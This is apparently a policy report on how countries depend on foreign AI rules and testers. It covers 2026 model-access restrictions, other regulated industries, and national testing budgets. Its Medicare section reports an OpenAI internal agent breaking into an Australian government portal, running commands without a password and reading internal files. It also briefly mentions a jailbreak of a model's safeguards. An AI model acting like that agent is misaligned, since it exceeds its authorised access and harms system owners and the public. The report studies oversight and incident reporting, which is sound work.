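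Public reports may be the most dependable benefit, because nobody can withhold them once they are published. But they are general and often late. A review published in February could not cover the incidents that UK AISI recorded in July, and it could not be tailored to the models a particular country's hospitals would buy. Published tests may also leave out details that would help an attacker, and defenders sometimes need those details. Somebody also has to read the material and tell the right ministry about it. One well-placed official could do a good deal with it, but a government that employs nobody for this will get very little.

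### What does not arrive

SB 53 requires a developer to list the languages a model supports, but not to show that the model's safeguards work equally well in each, so a model could refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in a less common language. A foreign laboratory can find that a model is good at breaking into computer networks in general, but it cannot tell a country's government whether the country's power grid runs the software that the model is good at attacking.

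A country that doesn't act also has no say in how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU's code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. The code also requires developers to describe whether, and how, input from governments affects their decision to proceed with a model (Samwald and colleagues), but a government that has never stated a view cannot affect that decision. The code's objectives refer to harmful effects "in the Union", so developers may not assess dangers specific to a country outside it.

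A country that relies on foreign rules gets some remedies but not others. If a developer repairs a model that it runs on its own computers, the repair can reach every user at once. But California's penalties go to California, and SB 53 gives foreign victims no right to sue under it. A government that relies on a foreign regulator also can't act quickly when that regulator is slow. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) hoped that a British law could influence companies abroad through a "London Effect". They wanted Britain to rely on credible foreign assurances where possible, but to keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

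| What a country might want | Does it arrive without action? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Safer training, such as filtered data | Usually | The developer may launch elsewhere before it finishes the EU's process |
| Protection of the model from theft | Yes | Depends on how well the developer carries it out |
| Filters and staged access | Sometimes | The developer can vary them by country |
| Published frameworks, risk reports and evaluations | Yes | Redactions, delay, and the need for someone to read them |
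| Confidential filings in the EU, California and New York | No | The receiving authority decides whether it can share anything |
| Incident notices | Rarely in time | Reports go to other governments; public summaries come later and omit details |
| Remedies | Partly | Repairs may reach all users, but penalties and orders belong to the enforcing state |
| Tests in local languages | Only by chance | Foreign testers choose languages for their own needs |
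| Checks on national infrastructure | No | They require knowledge of, and access to, the country's own systems |
| A say over acceptable risk | No | Developers and other governments decide |

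## What happens when a partner withholds access or information?

A government that wants more than other countries' rules provide has to ask for it, and someone abroad decides whether to agree. The request may be for a model to test, a developer's evidence or a warning after an accident. In 2026 Anthropic or the US government kept models from foreign users or testers on at least four occasions. In a separate case, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI knew for about a month before telling the Australians.

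| When | What foreigners could not get | Who decided | Authority | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, for nearly every government except the American and British ones | Anthropic, as far as is known | Its own choice of customers | The EU reported an offer of access by early June |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals | US Commerce Department | Export control directive | 18 days |
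| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, for UK AISI | Anthropic; British officials suspected a US request | None stated | No confirmed end |
| September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models, for UK AISI until a US review | White House, according to unnamed officials | A request; nobody reported a legal order | Reportedly over by 11 October |

### Mythos Preview and the June directive

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists those given access as twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, over 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, the US government and UK AISI. The British institute is the only foreign government body on the list. In June, a minister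 made a slightly weaker claim, telling the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, cited UK AISI's tests of the model as evidence of a substantial step up in offensive cyber capability. Other governments could read UK AISI's published evaluation but could not try the model on their own systems.

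On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

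Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes the directive as "by several accounts" the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* traces the discovery to researchers at Amazon, while Stanciuc points to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic said the technique it had seen found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, but it was judging its own product and wanted it back on sale. UK AISI had helped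 to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. There is no sign that the Commerce Department asked for the institute's view before it acted.

American organisations got access back first. In late June the department approved a partial return of Mythos 5, Fortune reported, to what DW describes as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

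In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, and offered the US government wider early access to models that could affect national security. The US government therefore ended the dispute with better access than before, while its allies only regained the access they had lost. The European Commission had objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

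Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Nothing shows that this dispute caused the directive, but if such disputes do influence export decisions, foreign customers can do little about it.

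### The British testers in September and October

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September and did not give it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute later confirmed part of the story in a September letter, cited by The Indian Express, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

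The reason is less certain. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, though Minval Politika notes that nobody had confirmed this. By October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treated the American request as the cause. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it was, but it may well have been, since a company that coordinates with its government before widening access is not deciding entirely alone.

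The evidence for a broader American request is better. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, both unnamed. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The companies could decline a request, but after June both knew that the government could follow it with an order.

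Kelly links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. With only an ordinary subscription, UK AISI would start testing these models on the same day as any criminal who wanted to misuse them.

The American official's explanation was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also said that US review before UK tests had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Business Standard calls it a change of policy. Both could be partly right. The US government and UK AISI each tested Fable 5 before its launch, which is compatible with a rule that the US tests first, provided the American tests finished early enough to leave the British some time.

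On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC attributes the withdrawal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list every model, and Google was not one of the companies named in the reported request. He also said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the newest models. His statement confirms that testing had continued or resumed, but it does not establish that UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

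### How serious was the setback?

The White House had a reasonable security argument for wanting to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and each additional organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. A home state with the legal power to examine models first would be careless not to use that power for the most dangerous ones.

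The Americans also did not cut Britain off completely. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release in September. Seventeen days passed between the reports of the request and the reports of its withdrawal, although the true start and end dates are not public. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If UK AISI's main job is to warn British companies before criminals can download something similar, a delay of two or three weeks uses up about a tenth of the warning time.

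A US-first rule could still do a lot of damage even if nobody refuses access. In an executive order signed at the start of June, Trump asked developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. If an American review takes all 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, UK AISI gets no time with the model before the public does. British officials could plan for this if they knew what the American review covers and how long it lasts. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and not published it.

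Restored access also depends on the same goodwill as before. Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Cabinet Office had apparently reached a similar view by August, when the Financial Times reported that the department had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Britain at least had a respected testing institute and a minister Washington would listen to, while a country of nine million might have neither.

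### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November.

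OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. At 2:42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

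Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. The cybersecurity team found it on 11 September, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

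| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had documented it | up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI's email | at least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the 92 days, but the Australian government's handling added more than a week. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. By that measure, the day and a half that the email sat unread was long enough for a weakness to be exploited.

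The company also had better ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Its security team had known of the breach for weeks by then, though it is unclear whether Altman knew.

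A parliamentary inquiry into AI took up the case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October, but Altman did not. Kwon apologised (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*) and gave an assurance that new measures would prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

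OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could currently choose whether to report a breach by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in writing that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, but the police answer does not establish that. So far the inquiry seems to have produced testimony and written answers, but no findings of its own.

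A separate government review progressed faster, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. They include a requirement to report incidents within a fixed time and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Five ways that dependence fails

Relying on a partner works only if the partner is willing to share information, shares it in time, and examines what matters to the receiving country. The partner must also keep doing this after a change of government, and report problems the receiving country has not heard of.

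The June directive is the clearest case of denial, because a foreign government cut off people who were already using a product. The denial was narrower with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, where governments could not examine a model that might endanger them. National testers alone would not have prevented any of this. Britain had some of the best in the world and still went without Mythos 5.1. Testers could have reduced the harm in June by working out in advance which other model a hospital or bank should switch to. Andrew Bloster, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of models that a government could pull from the global market. A government can respond to that worry by arranging a second supplier or downloading an open-weight model, as long as somebody has checked that the substitute is good enough.

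The September request would have delayed British testing without forbidding it, and the EU had to negotiate for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos. Good testers cannot speed up access, but they can shorten the time between receiving a model and warning people about it. UK AISI had Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, so the British government could warn businesses about a week after the announcement.

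**Different priorities.** Most of Anthropic's named partners for Mythos Preview were American. People in other countries still benefited somewhat, since a company that uses the model to repair an operating system will normally send the repair to customers everywhere. But none of these partners had a reason to check a statistics portal in Canberra, the kind of system OpenAI's agent broke into two months later. National testers help most with this kind of failure because they can choose to test their own country's software and languages, provided they have a capable model. An open-weight model might have been enough to find the weakness in the Medicare portal, although nobody has shown that.

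None of the 2026 cases directly shows the effect of a change of government, because the same administration held office in Washington throughout. But they do show that policy can reverse without an election. The administration imposed the export controls and lifted them within 18 days, and later reportedly made and withdrew its request about British testing.

The official American testing centre has been unstable too. In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White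 House could alter or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Whichever happens, a country that relied on the centre's published reports must do without them for now. National testers could fill part of the gap, but only for models they can access.

**Silence about an incident** differs from the other four failures because the receiving country does not know that anything is missing. Australia did not know in July that it had anything to ask OpenAI about. Its existing AI Safety Institute learned of the breach no earlier than the prime minister's office did. Pre-release access would probably not have helped, because the agent was internal and there was no upcoming launch to prompt a test. A more secure portal could have stopped the break-in, and closer monitoring of the server might have revealed it in June.

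Australia's planned reporting duty would address another part of the problem. Had it existed in 2026, it could have removed most of the 29 days or more during which OpenAI knew what its agent had done and said nothing. It could have done little about the weeks before OpenAI noticed.

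## What have other industries learned from relying on foreign regulators?

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, banks and personal data have relied on their foreign counterparts for decades. They have detailed rules for dividing the work, and some serious failures to learn from. Medicines regulators have the best record of the four, largely because an authority that relies on a foreign assessment can read it.

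### Medicines

The World Health Organization's good reliance practices, published in 2021, describe four ways a medicines regulator can use a trusted foreign authority's work. The least demanding is to check that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, which the other three also require. The regulator can also confirm that the foreign conclusions hold at home, where patients may have different illnesses or heat may spoil the drug sooner. It can do a shortened review of the data with the foreign report as a guide, or share a full assessment with other authorities.

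In January 2024 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened a route of this kind, called the International Recognition Procedure. A company can use it if one of the MHRA's reference regulators has already approved the same medicine. The reference regulators are the national regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, and the medicines agencies of the EU and the European Economic Area.

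Under the September 2025 version of the MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, a medicine could take the faster Route A if its foreign approval was less than two years old and nothing about the case was unusual. Any of more than twenty complications sent an application to Route B instead, such as the drug being the first of its kind or the company wanting to use a factory that the foreign regulator had never assessed. In July 2026, the agency cut the maximum age of a foreign approval under Route B from ten years to five, according to the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British innovation centre.

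The MHRA decided every recognition application on time in September 2026, and 96 percent of them on time since April. Its median times that month were:

| Route | Time limit | Median, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Route A | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recognition, Route B | 110 days, plus a pause of up to 60 days for the company's answers | 109 days |
| Full national assessment, established substances | 210 days | 200 days |
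| Full national assessment, new active substances | 210 days | 86 days |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that the agency assessed new substances from scratch in less time than Route B took. One month covers few new drugs, and the routes handle different products, so the comparison is rough. But earlier figures also suggest that recognition isn't always quick for new drugs. Wang, Zhang and Uddin, in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, counted 456 decisions by May 2025. The fourteen new active substances on Route B took 184 days on average, which may include the pauses. Eleven of them relied on European approvals, and all eleven were available in the EU before they reached the British market.

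The British agency, the MHRA, still checks a lot itself. The company has to supply the foreign regulator's assessment, and the MHRA wants it complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. For an American drug, that includes the medical, chemical and statistical reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its staff's questions and the company's answers. The company must also list the scientific and technical differences between its American and British applications and disclose any refusal by another reference regulator. British staff then check the factories' certificates and the plan for managing the drug's risks in the UK. They can reject the application if the evidence is too weak.

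The agency also won't accept a foreign approval that relied on another regulator's. Without that rule, five regulators could appear to agree on a drug that only one had examined.

Relying on a foreign regulator is easier when its standards are similar to the home country's. Britain applied EU medicines law until the end of 2020, and the head of its recognition procedure for medicines told Citeline that companies with an EU approval could expect a decision within 60 days, while others might wait longer (*UK's International Recognition Procedure*). The trade body Medicines UK found that 85 percent of applications based on EU approvals finish in under three months, according to Pharmacy Business.

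Britain relies on foreign medicines regulators but has also expanded its own, the MHRA, from 1,416 staff in 2024 to 1,693 in 2026. Citeline's *UK MHRA* reported that the agency wants to assess at least half of new innovative therapies itself. According to *From benchmarking to global leadership*, Singapore also uses foreign assessments, but it has built enough expertise that at least nine other authorities, including those of Australia and the UK, now treat it as a reference regulator. Poorer countries may have less choice. *Trust Beyond Borders* questions how much independence their regulators keep when a lack of money pushes them towards a few trusted agencies in rich countries.

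A trusted agency can also lose its standing. In Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap* (2025), critics said that recent actions had put at risk the FDA's position as the world's most respected drug regulator. If they are right, the MHRA can still judge each American review on its merits, but a regulator that relies on the approval letter alone would have to decide whether to trust the FDA as a whole. The lesson from medicines is that reliance is safest when the receiving regulator has the full assessment and staff who can disagree with it.

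### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design. Other countries then validate that certificate without repeating the whole assessment, though they usually look more closely at new or unusual features. International rules require the design country to keep sending safety information to countries where the aircraft is registered.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a variant of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the certificate the same month. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software used only one sensor at a time and could repeat the command after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) lists both faults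 as safety issues in its review.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added pilot instructions to the flight manual, according to the agency's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The directive didn't mention MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, from a congressional committee. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

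| March 2019 | Authorities that grounded the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the UK and other European states, then EASA for the whole EU; India that night |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 11 March, after China had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA told other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy. Most of the authorities that grounded it over the next day had little evidence beyond two similar crashes of a new aircraft. Canada waited to ground it until satellite tracking data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike, and the United States grounded it within hours of Canada.

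The FAA later asked an international panel to review its certification of the 737 Max. The panel included members from nine foreign authorities, among them China's, Indonesia's and Europe's (Bellamy, 2019). It found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design and that those it assigned had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, the Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators on the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

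The FAA had also delegated some approvals to Boeing's own employees, and the panel found signs that the company had put undue pressure on some of them. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as effectively auditing its own design. Foreign authorities that accepted the certificate in 2017 therefore relied partly on Boeing.

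Deciding when to let the aircraft fly again was much harder than grounding it. EASA refused to let the FAA approve the design changes on its behalf, and both EASA and Transport Canada sent their own pilots to fly the modified aircraft. The FAA cleared it on 18 November 2020. Canada followed in January 2021, and EASA on 27 January, ten weeks after the FAA. EASA and Transport Canada also added their own conditions, such as letting pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning that could distract them in an emergency.

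Almost any government can ground an aircraft, but it needs engineers and test pilots to judge the repair. A country without them can protect itself for a while by keeping the aircraft grounded, but it will depend on someone else to tell it when to lift the ban.

### Banking: BCCI and Icesave

A bank that operates abroad has a home supervisor, in the country of its legal seat, and a host supervisor in each country where it takes deposits. Under principles first set out in 1975 by the Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, the home supervisor is mainly responsible for checking that the whole bank is solvent. The host's powers depend on the legal form of the local office. The host can license and supervise a subsidiary much like a domestic bank because a subsidiary is a separate local company, whereas a branch is part of the foreign bank.

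The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited this division. It had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, most of its senior managers in London, and offices in about 70 countries. Luxembourg's small supervisory authority lacked the staff to examine the whole group and had few local customers to protect. For years BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditing firms, so neither could see everything. Supervisors from several countries began meeting about the bank in the late 1980s, but none took responsibility for the whole group.

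The Bank of England and other authorities closed BCCI on 5 July 1991, after its auditors reported very large-scale fraud. The bank owed more than $10 billion. Britain's deposit protection scheme, funded by other banks, covered three quarters of each depositor's first £20,000, up to £15,000 each. Scotland's Western Isles council had about £23 million in the bank. Abu Dhabi's rulers and government, the majority shareholders, agreed to pay about $1.8 billion. The liquidators recovered most of what creditors had lost, but this took about twenty years.

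In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards for supervising international banks. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise each bank as a whole, and a host authority that finds the home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or refuse to admit it.

That safeguard did little for the customers of Icesave, an online savings brand of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki, because European law limited a host country's right to refuse. A bank from any country in the European Economic Area could open branches in the others while remaining under its home supervisor's authority. Landsbanki launched Icesave in Britain in 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008, five months before the bank collapsed. By then, about 300,000 British savers had roughly £4.5 billion in Icesave accounts, and about 125,000 Dutch savers had around €1.7 billion.

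Iceland's deposit guarantee fund couldn't pay even the European minimum of about €20,000 per saver. Britain therefore repaid its retail savers in full, using its own compensation scheme and public money, and the Netherlands repaid savers up to €100,000. The two governments asked Iceland for about €4 billion, or more than €12,000 for every Icelander. Icelandic voters rejected repayment agreements in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 the European Free Trade Association's court ruled that Iceland had not broken the law on deposit guarantees. Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the British and Dutch claims, and the last payment was made in January 2016.

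Iceland's supervisor had too few staff for banks whose combined assets were around ten times the country's annual output. It also had little incentive to stop Icesave, which brought in foreign money when Icelandic banks badly needed it. After the collapse, the government moved domestic deposits into a new bank and left foreign ones with the failed bank. But it gave all depositors priority over other creditors, which is largely why the British and Dutch governments got their money back.

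British customers of another Icelandic bank, Kaupthing, were easier to protect because Kaupthing served them through a British subsidiary. British authorities could transfer the customers' savings to the Dutch bank ING within a day, although Britain still had to provide the money. The banking cases show that a home supervisor may look after its own citizens first, so a host country should decide before a crisis what it will control and who will pay.

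### Data protection and the Irish bottleneck

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is this lead authority for Meta, Google and several other large American companies. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

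A French user of Facebook could complain to the French authority, but the Irish regulator would normally lead the case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' complaint that nearly all major cases remained unresolved therefore concerned people across the EU. The regulator disputed the council's figure, and its defenders point out that it has since imposed far more in fines than any other European data protection authority.

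Other countries, however, pushed up some of the largest fines. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million in 2021 after other authorities objected and the board intervened. Ireland initially proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European data to the United States, but the board insisted on one, and in 2023 Ireland fined the company €1.2 billion. Technology companies are important employers and taxpayers in Ireland. That doesn't prove the regulator was lenient, but it explains why other countries worried about its incentives.

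Other authorities can also act alone in an emergency, for up to three months. Norway, which applies the regulation as a member of the European Economic Area, used this power in July 2023 to ban Meta from showing users behavioural advertising without their consent. Meta faced a daily fine of a million kroner for ignoring the ban. In October the board told Ireland to extend the ban across the European Economic Area. Norway could use the emergency power only because it had its own competent authority and knew enough about the case to justify the emergency.

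In November 2025 the EU adopted a reform that sets common rules for admitting complaints and hearing the parties. From April 2027 the lead authority will also normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases and a 12-month limit for simpler ones. The privacy group noyb, which brings many of these complaints, has criticised the new procedures as too complicated. Ireland will still lead the same cases, so the deadlines may reduce delays but can't do much when its regulator sees a case differently from regulators in other member states.

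The EU seems to have learned from this when it wrote the AI Act. The Act has the European Commission supervise general-purpose models through the AI Office, so a developer can't choose a lenient national supervisor for them by moving its European headquarters. The lesson from data protection is that countries waiting for a lead authority to act need deadlines and a way to overrule it.

### Do the same conditions exist for frontier AI?

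Medicines, aircraft designs and banks all need a licence from a home authority, but most frontier models have no such licence. Neither California nor the EU approves models before release, and China's decisions concern services for its own public. A country where a foreign model is used therefore usually has no approval from the developer's home country to recognise.

WHO allows regulators to rely on assessments by any "trusted institution", not only by other regulators, so a health ministry can use UK AISI's test results for an AI model in much the same way. But a small medicines regulator knows that another authority has reviewed the evidence and accepted legal responsibility for approving the medicine, while a health ministry with UK AISI's results may be the first authority anywhere to decide whether hospitals should use the model.

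AI also lacks **comparable standards**. Medicines regulators broadly agree on what a good clinical trial looks like, and companies can submit much of the same file to all of them. AI evaluators have no similar agreement on how to show that a model can't help someone attack a power grid. Test results depend on the tools, computing power and time that testers give the model, so a second institute may find a dangerous ability that the first missed.

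It is also hard to confirm that two countries are discussing the same product. A test of Fable 5's resistance to misuse, for example, would reveal little about Mythos 5, which has different safeguards. Updates cause a similar problem. The FAA treated the MAX as a variant of an old design, and an AI developer can likewise present a new version as a small change to one that evaluators have already tested. A receiving country could follow the MHRA and require a list of every difference between the version tested and the version on sale.

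Any such review would have to be quick. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a 60-day procedure like Route A would have taken up most of the time that Mythos 5 was the company's newest model.

**Access to the underlying file** may be easier to get from developers than from foreign regulators. The EU and California keep much of what developers send them confidential, and a small country has little chance of changing that. The MHRA requires the company to supply the file, so it doesn't depend on foreign regulators for it. A government could likewise refuse to buy a model for its hospitals until the developer hands over its full test results, including any from outside evaluators. Developers would have some legitimate reasons to hold back, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks is useful to attackers. But they would find it harder to turn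 down several countries asking for the same file than one small health service.

Even a foreign regulator's complete file can be wrong. The FAA knew too little about MCAS partly because Boeing hadn't explained it properly, and anyone who read the FAA's file would have known too little as well. The danger is greater with AI, where developers do much of the safety testing themselves. A country that receives such a file should therefore find out which results an independent body has reproduced.

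Foreign regulators have **aligned incentives** on some risks. Americans take the same pills as people abroad, so the FDA protects foreign patients when it protects Americans. The US government also has good reason to guard against models that help people make biological weapons or break into widely used software, and other countries benefit if it does. Icesave is the better comparison for harms that fall mainly abroad, such as those from a safeguard that fails only in Slovenian.

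**A reserve power to refuse** is the easiest condition to meet in law, but in practice refusing an AI model protects a country less than grounding an aircraft does. China can keep a 737 out of its airspace, while a national ban on an AI model doesn't stop criminals abroad from using it. Refusal therefore works best against harms from local use, such as bad medical advice, and hardly at all against cyberattacks.

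Regulators also have to decide when to lift the ban. If the developer says it has fixed the fault, someone has to check whether the fix works. EASA had its own engineers and pilots to do this after the 737 MAX crashes, and UK AISI could do it for Britain if the developer gave it access. A ministry with no testers would have to trust the developer or wait for another country's results.

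## What does national capacity cost, and what does it buy?

Britain spends roughly £1 per resident a year on UK AISI, the best-funded government body for testing frontier AI. The institute had a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) in the financial year from April 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets about an eighth of that. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026.

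| Body | Start | Budget per year, US$ million | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | 88 in 2025/26; 80 planned from 2026/27, before an increase in October 2026 | over 100 technical | Testing and research on security risks |
| CAISSI, United States | Announced November 2023 | 11; 28 requested for 2027 | – | Testing and standards, including study of Chinese models |
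| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | – | over 125 in 2025 | Supervising general-purpose models; promoting AI |
| Canada | November 2024 | about 7 (C$50 million over five years) | – | Safety research, partly through outside institutes |
| Australia | Early 2026 | about 5 (A$29.9 million, if spread over four years) | – | Testing and advice to government |
| Japan | February 2024 | – | – | Guidance on evaluation; standards |
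| South Korea | November 2024 | – | about 30 planned | Evaluation and research |
| Singapore | May 2024 | about 8 (S$50 million, if spread over five years) | – | Research on testing methods, at a university |
| India | Announced January 2025 | about 0.5 (the safety strand of a five-year AI programme) | – | Research shared among universities and other partners |

A dash marks a figure too uncertain to compare. The sterling conversions use a rate of $1.33, close to the one in The New York Times. For the institutes from Canada down, the figures are what governments announced at or before the start, and an institute may spend or hire less than promised. The EU AI Office differs from the rest because it has been able to give orders to developers since August 2026, and its staff include lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI.

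### Reconciling the British and American totals

The British science and technology department gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in total (DSIT, 2025). Mint gives the same two figures but describes the £240 million as received in 2025, when it is the funding planned for the four years after 2025/26. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations, although annual funding falls by 9 percent before inflation.

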